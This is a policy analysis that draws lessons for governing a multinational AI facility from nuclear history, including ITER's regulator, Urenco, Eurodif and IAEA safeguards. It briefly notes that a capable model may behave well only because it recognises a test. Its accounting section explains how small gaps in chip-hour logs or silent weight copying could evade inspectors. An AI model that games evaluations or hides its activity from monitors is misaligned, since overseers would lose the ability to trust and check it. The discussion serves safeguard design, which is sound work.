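| Nuclear safety section | Director-general, through the safety and quality department | Only of the project teams | Not among its listed duties |
| International Labour Organization tribunal (CERN staff) | No one at CERN | Yes | No |
| ASNR | French law | Yes | Yes |

An AI organisation overseen only by its internal bodies would have independent accountants but no independent safety authority. Its council could order a shutdown, but a council that meets twice a year would be too slow unless it had delegated that power to someone on duty.

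### Does AI have equivalents?

ASN could stop ITER because French law named it as the single authority, gave it technical requirements to check, and let it withhold permission for the next stage. AI regulation has only some of these features.

The European Commission is the named authority in the EU, but it does not license training runs and has little power over models that a facility uses only internally. Some AI companies have agreed to give outside assessors access, but no licence required them to.

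An AI regulator would also need an explicit duty to prevent harm abroad. ASNR protects workers, the public and the environment from a hazard whose effects would be worst near the site. A regulator in State B with a similar mandate might ignore the break-in in State D.

Technical standards are less developed for AI than for nuclear facilities. ASN, France's nuclear regulator, could compare ITER's planned neutron output with a fixed limit, but there is no agreed measurement for distinguishing a safe AI model from a dangerous one. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act determines which models need extra testing but doesn't set the standard for passing it.

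ITER suggests that regulation can start before the standards are complete. Some of the French rules came from a different kind of reactor, and the regulator replaced one of them after construction had begun. It could do this because ITER had to propose safety requirements and provide the evidence for them. An AI operator could likewise make a new safety case at each stage, for example before its agents first gained internet access. However, tests at one stage may be weak evidence about the next. A capable model might behave well because it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise when a fusion machine is run on ordinary hydrogen before tritium.

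Hold points are easier to adopt for AI facilities. Likely ones include starting a large training run, letting agents act on outside systems, and sending model weights to another site. Copying weights is the most like welding the ITER vessel, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy afterwards. An inspector can see whether ITER has begun to weld, but an operator could copy a file without leaving any visible sign. The regulator would therefore need reliable logs, or technical controls that prevent copying without its approval.

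Speed is a bigger obstacle. ASN took almost a year to review ITER's application, and nearly five years later the vessel is still unwelded. A new AI model could be out of date much sooner. An AI regulator would have to work on site and decide within days or weeks, so it would need its own technical staff before the first application arrived.

### Could one host's regulator become a national veto?

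Other members might object that this model lets one country's officials stop a project that everyone pays for, as France's nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, can at ITER. The ITER Council cannot vote to ignore a refusal by ASNR, and France could in principle use safety as a pretext to gain an advantage over its partners.

The regulator's procedures make this harder. ASN gave written, technical reasons in 2022, and ITER's own engineers confirmed the dimensional defects. Before its April 2026 decision, ASNR held a public consultation and sent a draft to ITER, which had no comments. ITER also had two months to challenge the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. This right of appeal is a safeguard, but partners who distrusted the host might also distrust its courts.

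There is little sign that the host side has used its position against a rival. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Practical interests help explain this restraint, since Russia supplies parts of the machine and Europe pays nearly half the construction cost, which makes delays expensive for the host side too. The same interests could have made the regulator too lenient, although its refusal in 2022 is evidence against that.

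The temptation would be stronger with AI. A host could halt the facility to give its own companies time to catch up, and its inspectors might learn enough about a model to help its military or intelligence services. The other members would be unlikely to accept a regulator that answered only to State B.

The treaty could let State B's regulator order a short halt on listed safety grounds, with written reasons, and require a technical panel from several member states to decide quickly whether to extend it. Inspectors from another member could join each visit, and the treaty could forbid all inspectors to disclose what they learned. However, panel members eager to use the model might overrule a regulator who was right. Requiring a large majority to lift a halt would reduce that risk but restore some of the regulator's veto.

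ITER also cannot move its half-built reactor out of France if France refuses permission. An AI organisation ordered to halt in State B could switch to its copy in State C, so a common safety agreement like the one at CERN would have to require State C's regulator to enforce the halt until the panel had ruled.

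## What happened when states shared nuclear fuel plants

Shared uranium enrichment plants are a closer comparison for a multinational AI facility than the ITER fusion reactor, because partners in an enrichment plant have to worry that the host state will seize it and use it against them. ITER's partners have little reason to fear this from France, which hosts the reactor.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The same centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium from heavier, can produce both. Reaching reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A host that seized a shared plant could use it to make bomb material, and a partner that learned how the centrifuges worked could build a secret plant at home.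 An AI facility faces similar risks, since a host could seize its chips and a partner could copy its model weights.

### The 1946 plans for international ownership

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department. They did not trust inspection alone to catch a government that cheated, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Governments and companies could do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, under licence.

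Each plant would still be inside some country, and the consultants thought a UN guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. They relied instead on the authority's charter, which would spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and would be at no disadvantage.

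The idea also depended on other countries having time to respond to a seizure. A seizure would be a clear warning, and the consultants estimated that the country responsible would then need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war. The authority would keep stockpiles small and "denature" material so that nobody could use it in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was.

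Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), on 14 June. It would still spread plants among countries, but it added penalties, fixed in advance, for seizing a plant or deliberately interfering with the authority's work. No member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. Baruch wanted them to be fast because a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

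The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. In December 1946, ten members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail. Stalin was committed to a Soviet bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike Soviet facilities. The order of the steps made this worse, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. The United States could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan.

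So nobody tested whether spreading the plants would have deterred a seizure. The dispute over the order of steps could easily return if one member of an AI organisation had a much stronger model than the rest. That member could hand over the model's weights early, with little assurance that the others would keep to the treaty, or withhold them and leave the others to doubt its promises.

### Urenco

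In the *Treaty of Almelo* (1970), the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together and set up a joint company, Urenco. The treaty took effect in July 1971, and the company registered in England the next month. Each country was to build its own pilot plant, but the German one was built in the Netherlands "for political reasons", according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. Urenco now has plants in all three countries and in the US state of New Mexico.

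The treaty separates the business from control of the technology. Shareholders and a board run the company. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and a German holding company owns the rest. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* lists the energy companies E.ON and RWE as equal owners of that holding company. A Joint Committee of government representatives supervises Urenco to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee can settle questions about the treaty that Urenco raises, and it had to approve certain clauses in the main contracts while Urenco was building its first capacity. The treaty also commits all three states to a common policy on keeping centrifuge information secret (Dutch government, 1970).

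Urenco explains that further treaties, signed in Washington and Cardiff, apply the same conditions in the United States and France. A separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, develops and makes the centrifuges, so a country can host a working plant without knowing how to build them. A later treaty published by the UK government describes the firm as owned equally by Urenco and Areva, a French nuclear company.

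No host state has seized a Urenco plant. The hosts are close allies with many other ways to settle disputes, so this is weak evidence of how less friendly partners would behave.

The arrangement failed to keep the designs secret. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which built its own enrichment plant and later nuclear weapons. This happened without anyone removing a machine from the Netherlands or any host government breaking a promise. A theft of model weights would be similar, except that the weights would not take years to put to use, as the centrifuge designs did.

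### Eurodif

France gave its foreign partners in Eurodif less. Eurodif enriched uranium at a single French plant with French technology, and the partners helped pay for the plant in return for fuel. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Italy held 25% of the shares, and Belgium and Spain held 11% each. Another 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company owned 60% by France and 40% by Iran, which gave Iran an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif.

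Iran, then under the Shah, lent $1 billion in 1974, which entitled it to buy 10% of the plant's output. It paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders, who had little interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying the same year the plant began operating.

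Iran then wanted its loan back, and French companies wanted compensation for cancelled contracts. The companies asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments, and Iran pleaded state immunity. In *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, France's highest civil court ruled in 1984 that immunity does not protect a foreign state's funds if the state has assigned them to the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim.

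Tehran also changed its mind about the fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French press reports that a last-minute request for enriched uranium held up a settlement in July 1991. The settlement at the end of that year gave Iran $1.6 billion, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel. Iran remained an indirect shareholder. According to a French document reposted by the website Akhbarboom, Sofidif took part in the supervisory board's work and collected dividends, but Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

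Eurodif is better evidence of what a foreign share is worth once relations break down than of a host cheating its partner, because Iran cancelled first. Iran ended up with a claim for money that took twelve years to settle. A state that paid for part of a data centre in State B could end up in the same position, and the chips would be worth very little by the time it got its money back.

Eurodif protected French technology, and Iran learned nothing from its partnership in the venture. Iran later obtained, through Khan's network, centrifuge designs that had leaked from Urenco.

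### The trade-offs in the IAEA's 2005 report

By the early 2000s, governments worried that more countries would acquire enrichment plants. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) identifies this fear as the main reason for renewed interest in joint ownership. In June 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts to examine the options. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they listed five approaches, starting with long-term commercial contracts. The more ambitious ones included IAEA-backed supply guarantees and new jointly owned plants.

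*Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005) treats a multinational workforce as a safeguard, because colleagues from several countries make it harder to divert nuclear material unnoticed. It also describes how a host could defeat the arrangement by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons) and running the plant alone. The IAEA's expert group did not agree on how valuable each option was.

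They also listed the leak of sensitive technology as a risk, which conflicts with the first point. More foreign staff means more people watching the host, but also more people who could steal the technology, as Khan did. The conflict is sharper at an AI facility because an engineer with direct access to the weights may be able to copy the whole model, whereas an inspector can watch a centrifuge hall without learning how to build a centrifuge.

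### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A bank of reactor fuel avoids most of this problem because it involves no enrichment technology. The IAEA's board authorised one in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July, according to the IAEA. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015. The IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement* describes the bank as "a supply of last resort" for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons other than a commercial dispute.

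The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may buy it. There are up to 90 tonnes of it, according to AsiaNews' *Nuclear fuel bank in Kazakh site under international control* (2015). Staff at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan look after the material under Kazakh safety rules. NS Energy reports funding of $150 million, enough for ten years. The money came from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the EU and five governments, including Kazakhstan's.

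Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the IAEA's uranium bank. The uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb, and Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country. Delivery is more vulnerable because Kazakhstan has no outlet to the open sea, so the IAEA also had to sign an agreement with Russia in June 2015 to move the uranium across Russian territory. An AI organisation could depend on a neighbouring state in the same way if the host's main network cables crossed that state's territory.

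The nearest AI equivalent would be a spare copy of the model's weights and some reserved chips for members that had lost access to the main site. Theft of that reserve would be far more serious than theft of reactor fuel, because the thief could run the model without further work.

### Germany's proposal to change the status of the land

In May 2007, Germany proposed a new enrichment plant outside any country's control. The IAEA's *Assurer l'accès au combustible nucléaire et à des services d'enrichissement* (2008) includes the updated proposal. A host country would donate the site, and the IAEA would have sovereign rights over it, according to World Nuclear News' *German multilateral enrichment project up for discussion* (2008). Interested states or their companies would own the plant and run it commercially.

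This goes well beyond the host agreements of CERN or ITER, which leave the land under the host's sovereignty. If the host sent in troops, it would look more like an invasion than a dispute over how to read a security clause. But the IAEA has no army, and the host's troops would still be just outside the fence, a problem Oppenheimer's group recognised in 1946. Somebody would also have to license the plant, police the site and deal with accidents, since the host would no longer have its ordinary authority there.

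Nobody has built such a plant. An AI facility on this kind of land would avoid most arguments about when State B may enter, but State B would still control the power lines.

### The quarrel over a consortium with Iran

According to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* (2025), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a regional enrichment consortium in May 2025 with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and possibly the United States. Under the proposal, enrichment would continue in Iran, with representatives of the partner countries permanently on site.

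On 31 May the United States proposed a different consortium, based on an idea from Oman. The IAEA and the United States would monitor it, and Washington wanted its plants outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Iran would have to stop all enrichment at home once it began to benefit from the consortium or from new power reactors, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

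An Iranian official replied that a consortium was acceptable if it was inside Iran (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that ending enrichment in Iran was "out of the question". *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) discusses putting the plant on an island, although some state would still have to be sovereign over the island.

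Both positions are easy to understand after Eurodif. Iran had already paid for a share in a foreign plant and received no fuel. The United States had to consider that Iran could expel its partners from a plant on Iranian soil and keep the machines. Building similar plants on both sides, as the 1946 consultants had suggested, could not settle the dispute because the United States wanted no enrichment in Iran at all.

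The Washington Institute, an American think tank, was sceptical, noting that proposals for a consortium had generally failed to win support. Later in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, argued afterwards that a consortium had become the most logical option, partly because it would let Gulf states see what Iran was doing. Iran's UN ambassador also appeared to support the idea, according to Iran International.

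Talks resumed, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than 48 hours after a meeting in Geneva ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). In October US Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity, Murphy reported in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). By November the main obstacles were Iran's highly enriched uranium and access for inspectors, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). On 21 November Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as stalled.

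Iran still refuses to send the uranium abroad. Its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly thinks that doing so would make the country more vulnerable to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026). A government that believes keeping nuclear material at home protects it is unlikely to accept a share in a plant abroad.

### The models compared

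| Model | Owner | Who holds the technology | Who regulates | If the host defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plans (never adopted) | A UN authority | The authority | The authority, answerable to the UN | Other countries have similar plants; Baruch added penalties |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, German energy companies | Urenco and its centrifuge maker | National regulators, with a Joint Committee to prevent the spread of weapons | Plants in other countries keep running |
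| Eurodif | French and foreign shareholders | France | French authorities | Partners have a claim for money |
| IAEA fuel bank | The IAEA | No enrichment technology on site | Kazakh authorities for safety; the IAEA controls sales | Host gains only reactor-grade uranium; other countries have reserves |
| German proposal (never built) | Interested states or companies | Depends on the supplier | The IAEA would administer the site | Breach of the IAEA's rights over the land, with no force to defend them |
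| Iran consortium (not agreed) | Several states in the region | Disputed, along with the location | IAEA monitoring, perhaps with the United States | No agreed remedy; partners' staff could raise the alarm |

### What changes when the technology is a file

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 attributed the American nuclear lead to knowledge and physical facilities. It predicted that the knowledge would spread, but that a country with all the theory would still need many years to produce weapons. In AI, chips correspond to the facilities and model weights to the knowledge, but weights can be used without years of further work. If State B seized a running data centre, it could use the model the same day, and its partners would lose the year of warning on which the 1946 plans depended.

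Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have nothing like missing uranium to look for. If State B were forced to return the data centre, the partners would get their chips back, but State B would still have the model. Penalties like those Baruch proposed might deter states from stealing a model, but they could not undo the theft once a state had a copy.

Spreading AI data centres among members carries a risk that spreading nuclear sites did not carry in 1946. A second data centre in State C protects the partners if State B seizes the first, but it also gives thieves another place to copy the weights. The protection is also uneven, because State A has no data centre and would depend on State C if State B defected.

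Copying helps the partners in one respect. Eurodif had only one plant, so Iran could not turn to another when it wanted fuel. An AI organisation could fall back on its copy in State C if State C had enough chips to serve everyone. Without those chips, a member could be worse off than a buyer of nuclear fuel, because a country can store several years' supply of fuel but cannot stockpile the work it will need an AI model to do next year. A member with only network access would lose the service as soon as State B cut the connection.

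A host state may also gain more from seizing an AI facility than from seizing a nuclear fuel plant. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point where more capability stops helping. So two hosts with equal data centres might not stay equal for long if one seized its site and used the model there to improve its own AI.

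A combination of Eurodif and Urenco would probably suit an AI facility best. Most members would use the model without receiving its weights, as at Eurodif. The facility would borrow two features from Urenco, working sites in more than one host state and a committee of governments that controls where the technology goes. This arrangement would limit what members and their staff could take home, but a host could still copy weights running on its territory. The partners would therefore need technical protection for the weights before they chose the hosts.

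## How nuclear inspectors work inside a host state

Inspectors from the EU's Euratom and from the IAEA check what the centrifuges produce at Urenco's Dutch and German plants, so the partners do not have to rely on one another's word. The IAEA has done this work for more than half a century. Its inspectors cannot shut a plant down and can only make it likely that other governments learn of a diversion in time to react.

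### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. The process has eight steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
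2. It gives the IAEA design information for each plant, including the layout and the route that material takes. For a new plant, it must do so before any material arrives. Inspectors may have to study especially sensitive drawings on the state's premises.
3. It keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each area and reports changes every month.
4. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they need not measure everything again at each visit.
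5. During inspections, they compare the records with the state's reports, count items, weigh material and take samples.
6. IAEA staff evaluate the results. The director general sends the findings to the Board of Governors in a yearly report, as PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from an American national laboratory, explains.
7. The Board, which has 35 member countries, decides whether the state has complied.
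8. If it has not, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA's Board of Governors can act without proof that a state diverted nuclear material. It only has to find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state gains little legally by keeping inspectors out. A treaty for an AI facility would need the same rule, because proof that somebody copied a file may never turn up.

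### How much material inspectors can miss

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the agency's definition and its values of 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that both figures should be about one-eighth as large.

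Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. The books say that 210 kg should remain, but inspectors measure 207 kg. The balance is:

200 + 800 − 790 − 207 = 3 kg of "material unaccounted for"

The 3 kg gap may be material stuck in pipes and filters, or it may be measurement error. Suppose the errors in this balance have a standard deviation of 4 kg, so about two-thirds of balances would come out within 4 kg of zero when no material is missing. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 6.6 kg (1.645 × 4), so they would not raise one for a 3 kg gap.

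If somebody took 8 kg, the measured gap would exceed 6.6 kg only about 64% of the time. The loss would have to reach about 13 kg before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing it. At a plant ten times larger with the same percentage error, that threshold would be about 130 kg, or 16 significant quantities. Monthly balances would reveal a sudden theft sooner, but somebody who took a little each month could still hide it in the measurement errors. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

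The model agreement also limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. The maximum for the smaller plant would be about 850 inspector-days a year (30 × √800), compared with 50 for a reactor.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors had found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access than any such agreement allows. Inspectors then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings that were not open to them at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited regularly.

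Inspectors could not have found Iraq's secret nuclear work by checking its accounts, because Iraq had never recorded the work in them. The discovery depended on powers that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after its defeat. Even with those powers, inspectors met resistance, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when they tried to photograph a convoy carrying enrichment equipment.

In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to give inspectors some of these powers in ordinary times. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. States that accept it must disclose their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and equipment manufacturing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to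 IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, such as wipes from walls, which can pick up tiny particles of enriched uranium.

| Type of visit | Usual minimum notice | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours; some visits without notice | Agreed "strategic points" and records |
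| Routine, at most other plants | One week; some visits without notice | Agreed "strategic points" and records |
| Special inspection | As soon as possible after talks with the state | Additional places, with the state's agreement |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting | Anywhere on a nuclear site, other declared places, and elsewhere to take samples |

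A state can still limit inspections. It can reject individual inspectors, although the Board may step in if repeated refusals hold up inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, it can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and weapons-related secrets, provided inspectors can do their job. The Protocol also bars the IAEA from checking the state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so access is selective.

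The model agreement also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, State B could remove chips from the inspectors' accounts by calling them military.

### North Korea's refusal

After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more than once. Satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that might hold the resulting waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both.

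North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The inspectors did well to catch a false declaration within a year. But their right to a special inspection was of little use against a government that would rather leave the treaty than allow one.

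### Iran since 2025

The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since 15 May 1974. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors had already lost some access before the latest dispute.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The dispute was about unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to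 UN Security Council* (2026).

Inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but they have not seen the bombed ones. After the second war began in February 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow. An Iranian diplomat replied that access to the bombed sites would have to wait for a final agreement and an end to sanctions (Xinhua, *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections*, 2026). In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded a protocol for wartime inspections first (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

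On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was Iran's first referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The previous one, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that action is unlikely this time because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto any measure.

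At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi again asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. On 7 December, Eslami said no IAEA inspectors were in Iran, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

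The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, its most sensitive stock. That amounts to at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The estimate is for 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors call this a loss of continuity of knowledge. If they returned, they would have to measure everything again rather than resume the old accounts.

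Iran argues that the attacks caused the problem. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that Grossi saw no technical obstacle. In unusual circumstances, the model agreement requires the state and the IAEA to agree promptly on arrangements that still let inspectors do their work. Iran's request for a wartime protocol might fit that clause, but its blanket suspension of cooperation in 2025 is harder to defend.

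The attacks may also make other hosts more cautious, because a list of sites drawn up for inspectors can also be used to choose targets. The same concern could easily arise with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. A host that expected such attacks would have a reason to hide its data centres.

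### Euratom and the centrifuge halls

Euratom is a closer parallel to a joint AI organisation than Iraq, North Korea or Iran, which ran their own nuclear programmes. It is an international body that accepts inspection by another one. It legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in the EU's civil nuclear industry, though companies have the right to use them. It also has its own inspectors and can punish companies. In 1990, for example, the European Commission put a German fuel company under temporary administration for breaking the safeguards rules.

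When Euratom's members joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same job. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material for the members without nuclear weapons and reports to the IAEA, which checks Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements. Since 1992 the two have also shared instruments and divided some of the work. The IAEA must still reach its own conclusion so that the Europeans are not in effect inspecting themselves.

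Enrichment plants posed a harder problem, because inspectors had to enter the centrifuge halls to tell whether the operator had rearranged the machines to make bomb material, but they might learn secrets there. Six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology negotiated a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom between 1980 and 1983. At plants declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, at short notice. The operator has up to two hours to let them in and can use that time to cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors then look for changes to the pipework and can test for highly enriched uranium.

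The two-hour delay is acceptable because nobody could rebuild the pipework and remove every trace of highly enriched uranium in that time. A data centre operator, however, could stop a job, move the files and delete the logs in minutes. An AI agreement could still let the operator hide the model weights from inspectors, but inspectors would need immediate access or records that the operator could not alter.

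### Accounting for chips and computing

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder. They are separate items with serial numbers, so measurement error does not hide a loss. If a data centre has 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, inspectors should find exactly 115,000.

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how the chips have been used. They could ask the operator to account for every chip-hour, much as a nuclear plant accounts for every kilogram of nuclear material. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour, so about 7 million chip-hours, a tenth of the month's total, would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. If 1% of the chip-hours were missing from the logs each month, the operator could reach the threshold in about ten months without a large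 gap in any month's logs.

That threshold is also a poor substitute for a significant quantity. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design, but better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. Changing an existing model can take too little computing to show up in a chip-hour account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, weakened a commercial model's safety training.

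The joint facility's accounts would not reveal theft of the weights either. They would still balance, as Iraq's nuclear accounts did, if State B's army ran a stolen copy on its own chips. To detect this, the partners would need something like the Additional Protocol, with a right to visit other large data centres in State B. Those visits would help only if the copy needed a large data centre to run.

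Monthly accounts would be too slow for an AI facility. The model nuclear safeguards agreement gives states 30 days after the end of the month to report changes in their nuclear material, and the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapon-ready plutonium within about a month. Stolen model weights can be used at once, so inspectors would have to monitor the facility continuously.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

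In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier AI suits international inspection because it depends on huge, visible data centres and a handful of suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An International AI Agency could start with tests of frontier models, develop common safeguards, and later monitor compliance and pilot data centre inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share the technology's benefits.

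Belfield's plan addresses the enforcement problem that North Korea and Iran exposed. Countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import advanced chips, so the penalty would not depend on the Security Council. But chips already delivered would keep working, and the supplier countries would decide whether to honour the agency's findings about themselves and their allies. Smuggling would also weaken the penalty. Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

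The plan also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that.

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, develops quickly and is largely in private hands. Governments also disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, though it only weakly supports copying it.

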